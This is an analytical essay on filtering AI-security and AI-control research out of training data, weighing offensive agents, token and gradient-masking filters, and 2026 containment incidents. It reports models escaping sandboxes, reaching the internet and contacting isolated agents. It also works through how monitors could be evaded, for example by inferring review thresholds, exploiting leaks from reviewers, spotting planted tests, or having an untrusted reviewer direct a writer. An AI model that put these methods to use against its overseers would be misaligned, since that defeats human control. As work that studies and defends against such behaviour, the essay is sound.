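GPT-5, a large general-purpose model, averaged 86.3% on the nine tests, compared with 81.3% for the instruction-tuned RedSage, which had special security training. But OpenAI presumably didn't filter security text out of GPT-5's training data, so we can't tell from its score how well a large model would do without that text.

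All of these tests also measure answers to questions rather than performance on tasks. In their survey of related work, Zhuo and colleagues briefly describe two earlier projects, led by Zhuo, that generated artificial records of agents working through long hacking tasks. Training on these records improved results on several CTF benchmarks, so worked examples do seem to help agents hack. CTF scores don't measure how much such examples help an agent patch software or review a monitor.

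### The argument for teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues think developers should be adding offensive knowledge rather than removing it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Attackers will have capable AI agents whatever responsible developers do, because they can download open-weight models, strip out the safeguards or train their own.
2. Agents make attacks profitable against many targets that were never worth a human expert's time.
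3. Safeguards built into models, including data filtering, won't stop these attackers.
4. Defenders who only look for flaws can't predict which ones attackers will use or how, so they have to attack their own systems with comparable agents.

The first step is well supported. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot removed data from its training set, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups can do real harm with mid-tier systems. Filtering would have to become nearly universal to change this. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, the 2023 forum post that proposed filtering for cybersecurity, predicted that AI companies and open-source developers would have no strong incentive to include such material, but Cisco and Trend Micro have since built models around it.

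The second step compares the cost of an attack with the ransom. Suppose a small company would pay $5,000 to get its files back. Two weeks of an expert's work would cost an attacker more than that, but an agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in 200 attempts costs $2,000 per success, which leaves a profit of $3,000. Zhuo and colleagues are right that the agent doesn't have to be very good. The defence doesn't have to be very good either, because if better security cuts the success rate to one in 600, each success costs $6,000 and the attacker loses money. Failed attempts may also set off alarms and help defenders recognise the next one.

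Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals will avoid AI agents because attacks need stealth and reliability. They reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable but still made money. This seems fair for crude attacks on many targets, but less so for a break-in where a single mistake alerts the victim.

They are also right that a filter in one company's model won't stop an attacker who uses another company's. They expect a filtered model to work out the missing knowledge for itself, but that is a separate question.

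The fourth step uses offensive knowledge. A company may have 500 suspected flaws and enough staff to fix 50 this month. An agent that tries to exploit them can show which ones an attacker could use, and which minor flaws combine into a serious one. If fixing flaws took so little work that the company could repair all 500, it would have much less need for these predictions. For now that isn't realistic for most organisations, particularly those that depend on old, poorly maintained systems, which Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to target. These organisations are also the least likely to run their own offensive agent, so they would have to benefit from someone else's.

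### Defenders as a group and one developer's model

Even if all four steps are right, they show only that some defenders need offensive agents, not that a general-purpose model open to anyone with an account should have the same knowledge.

Zhuo and colleagues want developers to test each version of an offensive agent and decide where it may run based on its ability. The agents would stay in audited practice networks, cut off from the internet. Developers would use the agents' findings to train defensive agents that only detect, explain and repair flaws, and would release those to the public. Despite the paper's title, a developer could follow this plan and still filter its public model's training data, giving the knowledge to a separate model for defenders.

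The plan assumes that defensive skill can be separated from offensive skill. Patch suggestions and tests for old flaws are fairly safe to hand out. An agent that is good at detecting unknown flaws is harder to call defensive. Attackers have to find a flaw before they can exploit it, so making the public agent better at detection also lets it do more of their work.

If only one developer filters its training data, the effects on attackers and on defenders elsewhere are modest, because criminals and security teams can both use competitors' unfiltered models. The developer's own customers are affected most, since they must either use a worse assistant or go to the trouble of switching. If all the leading developers filtered, attackers could keep using older open-weight models while defenders lost their best tools, and Zhuo and colleagues' objection would be much stronger.

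The benefit for containment doesn't depend on what other companies do, because what a model knows about its own overseers matters to the company running it. Zhuo and colleagues assume a human attacker who wants money. They don't discuss a model that works against its own developer, and their argument concerns hacking rather than jailbreaks or control methods. It is a good argument against expecting a filter on CTF writeups to reduce cybercrime, but it does little to weaken the case for filtering control research.

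### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

A developer also has to defend itself against its own models, and it may want models with hacking knowledge to help. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then used teams of agents to look for other ways a model could get out. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI built these agents on its models with the strongest cyber capabilities and gave them code, configuration details and isolated copies of its infrastructure to work on. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries.

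After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut most of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. In other tests they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors. It resumed training on October 1 and described the exercise on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

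OpenAI also says the exercise gave some evidence that its existing protections worked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

One finding suggests that programming knowledge alone is not enough. The agents discovered a way to attack a data-compression tool that a lot of web software relies on. The Straits Times reports that the tool's source code had contained a fix for the underlying mistake since February. Nobody knew that the mistake was a security problem, and no new version came out. Programming skill was enough to fix the code, but the fix was recognised as urgent only when the agents looked for an attack. The tool's maintainers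 released updated versions after OpenAI told them, which also helped defenders outside OpenAI.

The episode shows that offensive skill can strengthen containment, but as with the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to say how much of the agents' skill came from the AI-security literature. OpenAI gave the agents the facts about its own systems at run time, and nobody compared them with human testers or with a model trained on less security text. METR and Redwood also hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found in their own review.

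OpenAI now runs such tests continuously. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it explains that it uses teams of its strongest models to test whether containment holds against models as capable as the ones inside. A tester weaker than the contained model can report that everything is secure when it isn't. OpenAI also plans a further round in which its own staff and researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models.

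Filtering seems only partly self-defeating, even though it can leave a developer's testing model unaware of certain attacks. If a developer filters its strongest model and uses that model to test the sandbox it runs in, the tester and the model inside are unaware of the same attacks, so the result is still informative about that model. The result becomes misleading if the model later learns the attacks through further training or from a document. It also doesn't show what a human intruder or another company's model could do. A developer who filters would still want at least one tester that knows more than the model it tests.

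### Adding the research back later

To limit the loss to safety research, Millidge suggested in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* training on alignment papers only after the base model had passed its safety checks. He thinks a specialised research assistant would probably need extra fine-tuning anyway, so the delay should have little downside.

The biology experiments suggest that restoring the knowledge could take more work than he expected, since later training on the missing material didn't bring the filtered models level with the unfiltered ones. More effective filtering may make the knowledge harder to restore, which helps a developer who fears tampering but is a problem for one who wants to turn a filtered model into a research assistant.

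There are reasons to think the developer would manage. O'Brien's team was imitating an attacker with a limited budget, while a developer can train for longer, choose better documents and mix in related material. Control research also builds on machine learning and software engineering, so a model that knows those subjects well has less to learn. This favours a narrow filter that keeps ordinary machine-learning papers. RedSage isn't much of a guide here because, although it improved a good deal with late training on a small collection, it started from a model that already knew the subject.

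Screening the base model doesn't fully cover the assistant produced by later training. The documents added in that training may have changed the model's behaviour, as Hu and colleagues found with documents about reward hacking. Any further tests would also be run on a model that has learned from those documents how the tests work.

His plan also mainly helps the developer's own researchers. A university group that studies AI control through a public model would get the filtered version unless the developer gave it access to the assistant. The group could put papers into the prompt, which might work nearly as well for a narrow task, such as checking an experiment against the method it follows. This would work less well for planning a new project. With only three papers in the prompt, the group couldn't learn from the model that another team had already tried the idea and found a flaw.

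## Whether a filtered model would rediscover the knowledge

A research group can deliberately restore the missing knowledge by putting control papers into a filtered model's prompt. A model may also regain the knowledge when nobody wants it to, which is called rediscovery. It could infer the knowledge from traces in documents that the filter kept, derive it from general principles, learn it through practice in reinforcement learning, or look it up at run time. If any of these is quick and hard to notice, filtering hinders defenders with very little benefit to the developer.

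To detect rediscovery, researchers have to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, because a filtered model's score can rise without the model regaining the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien's team wondered whether their filtered models did badly on the biology test partly because they had seen fewer questions in that format. So they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, with the biothreat material taken out. The filtered model's score rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered model's rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. Both models had become slightly better at taking the test, and the gap stayed just under ten points. It would have shrunk if the filtered model had been regaining the knowledge.

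### Why the attacks of 2026 don't settle the question

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through an unpublished flaw, but they had presumably read many writeups of other flaws and may have recognised the new one because it resembled them. Their escape therefore doesn't establish that a model trained without hacking writeups would have found the flaw too.

The same problem affects every attack by a current model whose developer trained it on the AI-security literature. Such attacks show that models can go beyond the literature they were trained on, but not what a model trained on none of it could do. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest to an exception, but Moonshot seems to have started filtering only at mid-training.

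O'Brien's filtered models are a cleaner case because the team filtered the training data from the start. But these were base models answering one question at a time. In the stricter version of the test, the researchers only compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model had no chance to reason. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models remembered but very weak evidence of what they could have derived. A better experiment would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same hard problems and plenty of time to think, then measure how much of the gap between them remained.

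### What a model can derive and what it can't

Any capable model could derive some of the AI-security literature from knowledge it already has, but other parts depend on choices that a developer could have made differently.

Suppose a company's coding agents take 100,000 actions a day and the company employs three people to review them. A model that has never seen a control paper can estimate that one person gets through perhaps 200 actions a day, so three people can check 600, or 0.6% of the total. Some automatic system therefore has to choose which actions the reviewers see. If it flagged every slightly doubtful action, the reviewers would fall behind, so it probably lets some of them pass. The model has derived one of the main problems in AI control from arithmetic and a general idea of how offices work, so removing every paper on the subject would have delayed it by only a few lines of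 reasoning.

Now suppose the company has hidden a decoy password file in one of 40 folders on the agent's machine. No task requires the file, so opening it raises an alarm. The model may guess that there is a decoy, since ordinary security teams use them too. But it can't work out which folder to avoid, because an engineer picked it at random. If the model opens the files in ten folders, it has a 25% chance of setting off the alarm. If it had trained on an incident report that named the folder, it could avoid the alarm every time. Keeping that report out of the training data therefore protects the decoy, however well the model reasons.

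Many facts fall between these two examples. An engineer who leaves a monitoring tool on its default settings could have chosen others, but a model can guess the settings because so many engineers keep the defaults. Such guesses can be wrong, as the Hugging Face agents' guess about their scorer was.

Filtering should last longest for contingent facts, which a model can't derive from general knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* similarly suggests that filters work best on precise facts that appear in few documents. Filtering is less durable for general control research, because a capable model could reconstruct much of it.

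### Inference from traces

A filter that removes whole documents misses short passages on the filtered topic in documents about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, describes the effect of such passages on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that Radford and his colleagues trained in 2019. The training documents were in English, but some contained scraps of French, such as a saying quoted in the middle of a sentence, and the model learned some basic French from them. A software changelog that mentions in passing which alerts a team switched off could teach a model about monitoring in much the same way.

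A model might also combine documents that are harmless separately. For example, a company might advertise for someone to review its AI agents' work during office hours. An employee might write in a blog post that the review team has only two people, and a status page might show that the backlog of alerts is usually gone by noon. A filter would keep all three pages, since none explains how to get past a monitor. Together they suggest that nobody reads the alerts at night. The model could not have derived this fact about one company from general principles, but it could infer it from these pages.

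This is called out-of-context inference, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues' *Connecting the Dots* (2024) studies models piecing together information scattered across separate training examples. Rathi and Radford cite it when they discuss loss masking, because a model that still sees the unwanted words could form some idea of their meaning from context. They got better results with placeholders, as one would expect if seeing the words were enough to learn something, but those results don't prove that models learned by inference.

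A study of a biology model gives more reason for concern. Evo2-7B is trained on genetic sequences, and its training data left out viruses that infect humans. According to the data company Scale AI, researchers fine-tuned the model on a small set of related viruses, and it generalised to the missing type within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on a single high-end chip. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, another account of the work, adds that in some cases the filtering had never really removed the knowledge.

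O'Brien's filtered language models were much harder to restore, and still trailed the unfiltered one after long fine-tuning on the missing subject. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough. A plausible explanation is that related viruses share much of their biology, so a model that learns about some of them has most of what it needs for the rest. Facts in a biology exam are less closely connected, so a model has to learn more of them one by one.

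If that explanation is right, CTF writeups probably resemble the viruses. Many software flaws are variations on a few types, so a model that learns some examples can generalise to others. A developer who filters out writeups and later trains the model on security advisories might accidentally restore much of the missing skill. A list of what one company's monitor fails to record is more like the exam facts.

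It is also unclear how the ability to infer filtered knowledge changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford's filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew, but the researchers describe them as improving more slowly on medical text, which implies that they did improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that the slowdown caused by the filter grows tenfold for every hundredfold increase in training computation. The filtered model would fall further behind, but it would still improve as much as an unfiltered model given ten times the computation.

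| Computation used to train the filtered model | Slowdown from the filter | Computation an unfiltered model needs to know as much about the removed subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 times | 0.1 units |
| 100 units | 100 times | 1 unit |
| 10,000 units | 1,000 times | 10 units |

In each successive row, the filter looks more effective, yet the filtered model knows more about the removed subject. The last column matters to a developer who wants to keep a model's knowledge below a fixed level, such as the level needed to get past a monitor. Rathi and Radford's models were small, so applying their results to much larger models requires a lot of extrapolation.

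Filtering more widely would leave fewer traces for a model to draw inferences from, but it would also remove more of what defenders use. Removing passages instead of whole documents would help with the scraps but not with the job advert and the status page, which contain nothing a filter would recognise. A company can limit those itself by publishing less about how it reviews its agents.

### Reasoning from general principles

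Zhuo and colleagues think that data filtering misses the main source of cyber risk. They argue that many attacks come from a general ability to reason about a system, infer where it is vulnerable, and construct an attack from first principles, rather than from memorised exploit text. Removing examples of exploits leaves this ability in place. They find this especially clear for the many obscure programs that never appeared in any training data. They also point out that a filter has to be comprehensive, while an attacker only needs to succeed occasionally.

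Zhuo and colleagues are right that a model can't have memorised an attack on a program it has never seen. But it may have learned how to attack such programs by reading about attacks on hundreds of others. They list a good understanding of security principles among the things an agent needs to find flaws in large software projects. If a model gets that understanding mostly from textbooks and documentation, a filter on writeups won't affect it, and their conclusion is right. If the understanding comes largely from worked examples, removing them also weakens the model's reasoning. Their position paper contains no experiment that could distinguish the two possibilities.

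The asymmetry is also less of a problem for containment than for crime, because a criminal with a downloaded model can fail repeatedly in private, while an agent that fails to get past its developer's monitor may not get another attempt.

Rathi and Radford's experiment gives a little evidence about whether models fill gaps by reasoning, because their filter removed medicine but kept biology, from which one could in principle work out a fair amount of medicine. They asked their 1.8-billion-parameter models health questions that people often search for, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Compared with the unfiltered model, the models trained with token filtering did about ten times worse on correctness and four times worse on relevance and coherence. So training on biology didn't enable them to work out much medicine. But models of that size can barely reason, so we can infer little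 from this about a model that can work on a problem for hours.

Several people have objected to filtering because humans once worked out all of this knowledge without reading it anywhere, so a sufficiently intelligent model could do the same. The developer can't remove the skills it would use, because they also make the model useful for everything else. Someone who raised this objection with O'Brien suggested asking the filtered models indirectly, by describing what a dangerous device has to do without naming it.

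The objection seems right in the long run, but rediscovery would take much longer in some subjects than in others. Biologists needed decades of experiments, and a model can't run experiments just by thinking. Control research is probably much easier to reconstruct, because much of it consists of thinking carefully about what an untrustworthy agent might do, and people did most of that thinking within a few years. Jailbreaks are somewhere in between. It takes little insight to see that safety training will have gaps, but finding the gaps in a particular model takes trial and error, and the agent may not have access to that model.

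A developer can't block reasoning without making the model less useful, but it can monitor that reasoning. A model that has to work out how its monitor might fail will often write down the steps, where another model or a person can read them, whereas a model that learned the same thing in pretraining may act on it without writing it out. The explicit plans in the Hugging Face agents' written reasoning suggest that even quite capable agents write out much of their planning. So a filter that only forces a model to rederive something can still help its overseers notice. This works less well for short inferences, which a model may make without writing anything down. The inference in the three reviewers example might be short enough for that.

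### Practice in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can check automatically whether a model has found the flag in a CTF exercise, so the developer needs plenty of exercises but no written solutions. The best-known demonstration of learning without human examples is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. CTF exercises resemble chess in having a clear test of success, but getting out of a real company's network is much less like chess.

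Reading still matters because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce what it did. In a hypothetical exercise with three steps, a model that has read similar writeups might get each step right one time in four, so it would solve the exercise about once in 64 attempts. A model that hasn't read any might get each step right one time in 100, so it would succeed about once in a million attempts and in practice learn nothing.

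If the developer also gives credit for each completed step, a model that hasn't read the writeups needs roughly 100 attempts to discover each one, or 300 in total, and then it can start improving. Filtering out writeups could therefore make a large difference when training rewards only the final result, but very little when the developer arranges tasks from easy to hard or rewards partial progress. Both methods make training faster, so developers have good reason to use them.

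Evidence about hacking in particular is limited. Moonshot's comparison doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of text. OpenAI thinks its agents learned during training to leave each other notes, which suggests that practice can produce behaviour that nobody specifically taught. But leaving notes is much simpler than breaking into a server, and the agents' training data surely included text about teamwork.

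Practice can also give a model contingent knowledge. Suppose a developer runs its real monitor during training and lowers the reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Each time the model misbehaves without losing reward, it learns something about what that particular monitor misses. Filtering the pretraining data would not prevent this, because the model could become good at avoiding alarms without having read about monitors, and possibly without ever reasoning about them explicitly.

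A developer can block this route in two fairly direct ways. Leaving hacking tasks out of training, as Moonshot did, keeps the model from practising breaking into systems, but it probably also makes the model worse at finding flaws for defenders. Keeping the deployed monitor's verdicts out of the reward does not hurt defenders, although the developer gives up one way of discouraging the behaviour the monitor detects. This second measure seems well worth taking for a developer who has already filtered out control research.

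### Looking the material up

A model with a search tool doesn't need to rediscover published knowledge. O'Brien's team tested how well filtered models use information they get at run time. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the biology papers that their filter targeted. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test once with only the questions and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

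The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the questions, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when also given the abstracts. In their summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the team suggests the small remaining difference may arise because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

The test made looking things up as easy as possible. The team compares it to a search that always finds the right document and returns nothing misleading or contradictory. The questions also required only basic reading. To use a long control paper against a particular monitor, a model would have to understand the paper, decide which parts apply, and adapt them. A model with no background in the subject might do this badly. So the experiment shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading an answer, but it doesn't measure how well such a model can apply what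 it reads.

A model may also not search for information about planted tests if it has never come across the idea. This protection is weak, since a single paper or blog post that mentions the idea will usually lead to others.

The team found one method, circuit breaking, that kept the filtered models from answering correctly even when they were given the abstract. No defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. An agent working inside a developer's systems usually can't fine-tune itself, so circuit breaking might be more useful against an agent than against a person who has downloaded the weights. But defenders can most easily make up for a filter by putting control papers in the prompt, and circuit breaking would keep the model from using them. That makes it seem like a bad choice for a model that does any security work.

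Alternatively, the developer can disconnect the agent from the internet, or let it search an offline copy of the web that omits the filtered documents. The developer also has to remove internal documents from any folders the agent can read. A company's own description of its monitor is much more useful to an agent than anything published, and engineers often keep such descriptions next to the code.

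### Would a perfect filter be useless?

One commenter developed Wei's worry about models that do their own research into a general argument against filtering. Even if a filter kept all the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, left everything else intact, worked for models of any size, and withstood fine-tuning, an agent with a search tool could still find the knowledge and use it. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to do so or monitor it at run time. If either of these worked, the developer wouldn't need the filter.

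This is a strong argument about human misuse. If a classifier blocks answers about making weapons, it doesn't matter whether the model remembered the answer or looked it up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) makes the related point that where a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model may not add much.

The argument is weaker when the concern is a model that evades its overseers, because a model that already has the knowledge doesn't need to run a search that would be visible to the monitor. Someone else in the same discussion made a similar point, replying that Wei was asking whether a model with tools could help with weapons, whereas sabotage and evading monitors may depend more on what a model can do without tools.

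Suppose each agent that lacks information about the oversight of AI agents searches for it once, a monitor catches 90% of these searches, and the developer shuts down every agent that is caught. The table shows how many agents would then have the information without anyone noticing.

| | No monitoring of searches | Monitoring of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 100% | 100% |
| Perfectly filtered model | 100% | 10% |

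In this example, filtering and search monitoring work only in combination, because the model could otherwise recall the information from training or search for it freely. The filter therefore depends on monitoring, even though monitoring was supposed to make it unnecessary.

The argument's other option was to train the model not to seek out or use the knowledge. A developer that could be sure this training had worked wouldn't need the filter or most of its monitoring. Developers filter and monitor because they can't distinguish a model for which it worked from one that learned to behave well only during training.

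The 90% figure is probably too high for agents that do security work. These agents regularly read about sandboxes and monitors for legitimate reasons, so a search with a bad motive looks like any other. Monitoring searches should work better for an agent that books travel or writes marketing copy, which has no reason to look up how AI companies detect sabotage. The filter is also most useful for agents like these, because their users lose almost nothing when the literature is missing.

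An agent could also get the filtered information from another agent's messages. A security agent could read a control paper for a good reason and mention what it learned in a note, and a travel-booking agent that read the note would have the information without searching for it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. A developer who relies on a filter would have to monitor what agents tell each other as well as what they look up.

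## Giving the knowledge to some models and withholding it from others

A company might want its security agents to know the AI-security literature and its travel-booking agents not to. It would then need two models, or one model that can run with or without that knowledge. Training a large model twice would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

### A filtered model with an informed branch

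O'Brien suggests pretraining one model on filtered data and copying it after mid-training. The original goes through normal post-training and serves the public. The copy first trains on the text that the filter removed, plus any other sensitive material, and then goes through post-training. Only people who register in advance can use this version.

He had biology in mind, and guessed that the general model would be enough for more than 99% of users. That may also be true of control research, which few people need. It is less likely to be true of hacking writeups, because many ordinary programmers want help with security.

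Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried something close to this with 800-million-parameter models. They trained a base model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and research papers. They then trained separate copies of it, each on about 40 million tokens of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, or a niche programming language that stood in for specialised code. They mixed in some general text so that the copies wouldn't forget it. The copies predicted text in their own subjects about as well as models trained on those subjects from the start.

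This went better than retraining O'Brien's filtered biology models, but Roland and colleagues measured only how well a model predicts the text of papers, not whether it can answer questions about them. Their cybersecurity text came from academic papers, possibly including some on jailbreaks, so it is unusually close to the material the proposal would filter. But the experiment can't show whether the informed copy would review a monitor well.

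As with Millidge's research assistant, tests of the base model can't guarantee that the branch will behave well after its extra training. If the developer isn't sure it will, it can let researchers ask the branch questions without giving the branch tools or access to the company's systems.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Each extra copy of the model costs money to run, which is wasteful if few people use it. Developers can instead keep one model and store the sensitive knowledge in parameters they can delete.

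Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, call their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently during training:

- When a classifier says that a text belongs to the subject, the whole network helps to predict it, but only the reserved parameters learn from it.
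- When the classifier is confident that a text is harmless, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- When the classifier is unsure, training proceeds normally and every parameter can learn.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The unsure category will contain some of the text the developer wanted to isolate. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted subject, knowledge from such text mostly didn't spread through the whole network. One model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This is probably because, once the reserved parameters have learned some Spanish from the labelled examples, further Spanish text mostly changes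 those same parameters.

This would be very useful for control research, where a classifier will miss a lot. But much more of that research might leak, because a passage about a gap in a monitor looks much like any other passage about software, whereas Spanish is easy to tell from English.

Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared it with two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model predicted biology worse than either, and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. It learned general knowledge about 5% or 6% less efficiently than a model trained normally. The team then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of an ordinary one:

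| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The models were tiny by current standards. The team expects a masked model, like a filtered one, could still use information that someone puts in its prompt.

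Roland and colleagues developed the idea further in a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each sensitive subject. The module learns from all of the text on that subject, while the general parameters learn from only some of it (about half in the 800-million-parameter experiment). Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 versions of the model from one training run. The modules also worked well together. The team compared them with small add-ons trained onto a filtered model, a version of O'Brien's branch that takes less compute. The add-ons did about as well one at a time but got worse when several were on.

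To imitate a poor classifier, the team hid the labels on half of the training data. They scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on the removed subjects equally well. The filtered model scored 85%, because it had trained on all the sensitive text that the filter missed. GRAM scored 60%, but not all of that reflects knowledge of the removed subjects, because much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

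The hidden labels were a randomly chosen half. A classifier for control research would make more systematic mistakes, such as catching the papers but missing informal blog posts. In their forum summary, Roland and colleagues list the study of such errors as future work. They also point out that removal seemed to work better as models grew to 5 billion parameters, but only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. The larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed not to know.

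GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about 500,000 tokens, perhaps the length of fifty research papers. Nobody knows yet how post-training affects the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

Unlike plain filtering, a removable module leaves the knowledge on the developer's servers, which is a weakness for containment. An agent that broke into the system running it might be able to switch its own module on, so the switch has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. On the other hand, a developer can give the same model the same tests with the module on and off. If the model behaves well only with the module on, it may have learned what the tests look like.

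### A filtered writer and an informed reviewer

Suppose a payments company uses a filtered model to write code and a model trained on the full literature to review it. The reviewer approves or rejects each change, and a separate program sends some changes to a person.

| Information | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The company's code and ordinary secure programming | Needs it | Needs it |
| How agents have evaded monitors | Doesn't need it | Needs it |
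| How a comment in the code could manipulate a model that reads it | Needs to know only that it shouldn't obey such comments | Needs it in detail |
| Which changes go to a person | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it |
| Which tasks are planted tests | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it |

The company may leak the knowledge through a shared prompt. Giving all agents the same instructions is convenient, but if those instructions list what the reviewer looks for, the writer sees the list too. The reviewer's comments can also leak it. For example, rejecting a change because "the nightly scan doesn't cover this folder" shows the writer a gap in the scan. The company could limit the reviewer to a fixed set of reasons, but the writer would then get less help with honest mistakes.

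Even a yes-or-no outcome can reveal the program's rule. Suppose the program sends a change to a person if it is longer than some limit between 1 and 1,000 lines, and the writer can see which changes it sends. The writer can find the limit within ten changes by halving the possible range each time. The company can prevent this by hiding the outcome or picking changes partly at random.

The withheld knowledge can also reach a writer model through its training data. After six months, the company may want to train a new writer on the old one's best work. If the records include the reviewer's comments, the new model learns what the filter had kept out. Using only the finished code would help, although code often comes with tests and notes that explain an old flaw.

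Finally, both models may search the same internal documents. If the reviewer saves its notes on past incidents there, the writer can find them. The company needs separate collections with separate permissions, which is familiar security work that companies often get wrong.

Now suppose the reviewer is the model that can't be trusted. It knows how oversight fails, and the company relies on its approval. But it can't write code, so it needs the writer to produce something harmful, either by accident or because the reviewer told it to. The fixed list of reasons makes it much harder for the reviewer to send the writer instructions.

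The company can also submit changes with known flaws and count how many the reviewer lets through. A reviewer trained on control research will have learned that companies do this, and might catch the planted flaws while ignoring real ones. Flaws copied from the writer's past mistakes would be harder to recognise as planted.

It would be worse to have the informed model write the code and the filtered one review it, because one model would then have both the knowledge and the means to use it. A company that has to trust one model with the literature should probably choose the one that can do the least.

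### Facts that no model should have

The last two rows of the table resemble the stricter of the two tiers of secrecy that Millidge describes in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. This tier withholds exact tests, and anything else that seems critical to detecting misalignment, even from a trusted research assistant, so the plan still offers some protection if the developer has misjudged the assistant.

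Developers increasingly want models to help with the tests, but a model that designs a test knows what is in it. A developer could have the model propose fifty tests, then have people choose five and alter them without showing the model. The model would know what sort of test to expect but not the details. This takes more human work, and people may be worse than the model at judging which tests are good.

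### Offensive agents in closed ranges

Zhuo and colleagues propose confining offensive agents instead of withholding knowledge. The agents would stay in closed practice ranges, and only their findings would pass to the defensive agents that developers release. The ranges would be faithful copies of real systems, with logs that nobody can secretly alter. The findings would include patches and regression tests, which check that an old flaw has not returned.

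Some offensive knowledge gets out with the findings, because a regression test usually contains an input that triggers the flaw. That seems acceptable once people have installed the patch.

Containing the models within the test range is a bigger concern. In July 2026 the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet during CTF-style tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. The day before, the UK's AI Security Institute had noticed unusual data transfers during its own evaluations of OpenAI's models, and contained the activity within about an hour. Both organisations specialise in this work, so a less experienced one should expect similar failures and may take longer to notice them.

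If an offensive agent is untrustworthy, the range holds the model best able to escape it. It makes sense to contain the most knowledgeable model most strictly, and OpenAI has applied its stricter security requirements to its Astra model and to all other cyber-related work.

Isolating the agent doesn't stop it from leaving a serious flaw out of its report. The developer can plant some known flaws and see how many the agent finds, or compare its report with another model's. Neither check is conclusive, since an agent could report every flaw except one it deliberately withholds.

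### Checking who the user is

Some companies already limit access according to who is asking. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, whose hacking ability it had tried to reduce, with safeguards that block high-risk security requests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, people who do legitimate vulnerability research, penetration testing or red-teaming can apply to a Cyber Verification Program.

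Verified users presumably get the same model with fewer blocks. If so, the programme controls what people can get out of the model and has no effect on what the model knows. It can reduce crime but can't make the model worse at evading its overseers. O'Brien's branch would use the same kind of registration to decide who may use a model that knows more.

Verifying users offers no protection against an untrustworthy model and could make one more dangerous, because verified users are the people most likely to give it security tools and confidential code.

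Verification also makes access harder for outside researchers. An established security firm can easily prove what it does, but a student or an independent researcher may not be able to. Someone who wants to show that a company's safeguards are weak may need that company's permission to use the informed model. They could study an open-weight model instead, but their findings might not apply to the company's model. A developer that keeps an informed branch should probably let an outside body decide some of the applications for access.

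### OpenAI's offline copy of the web

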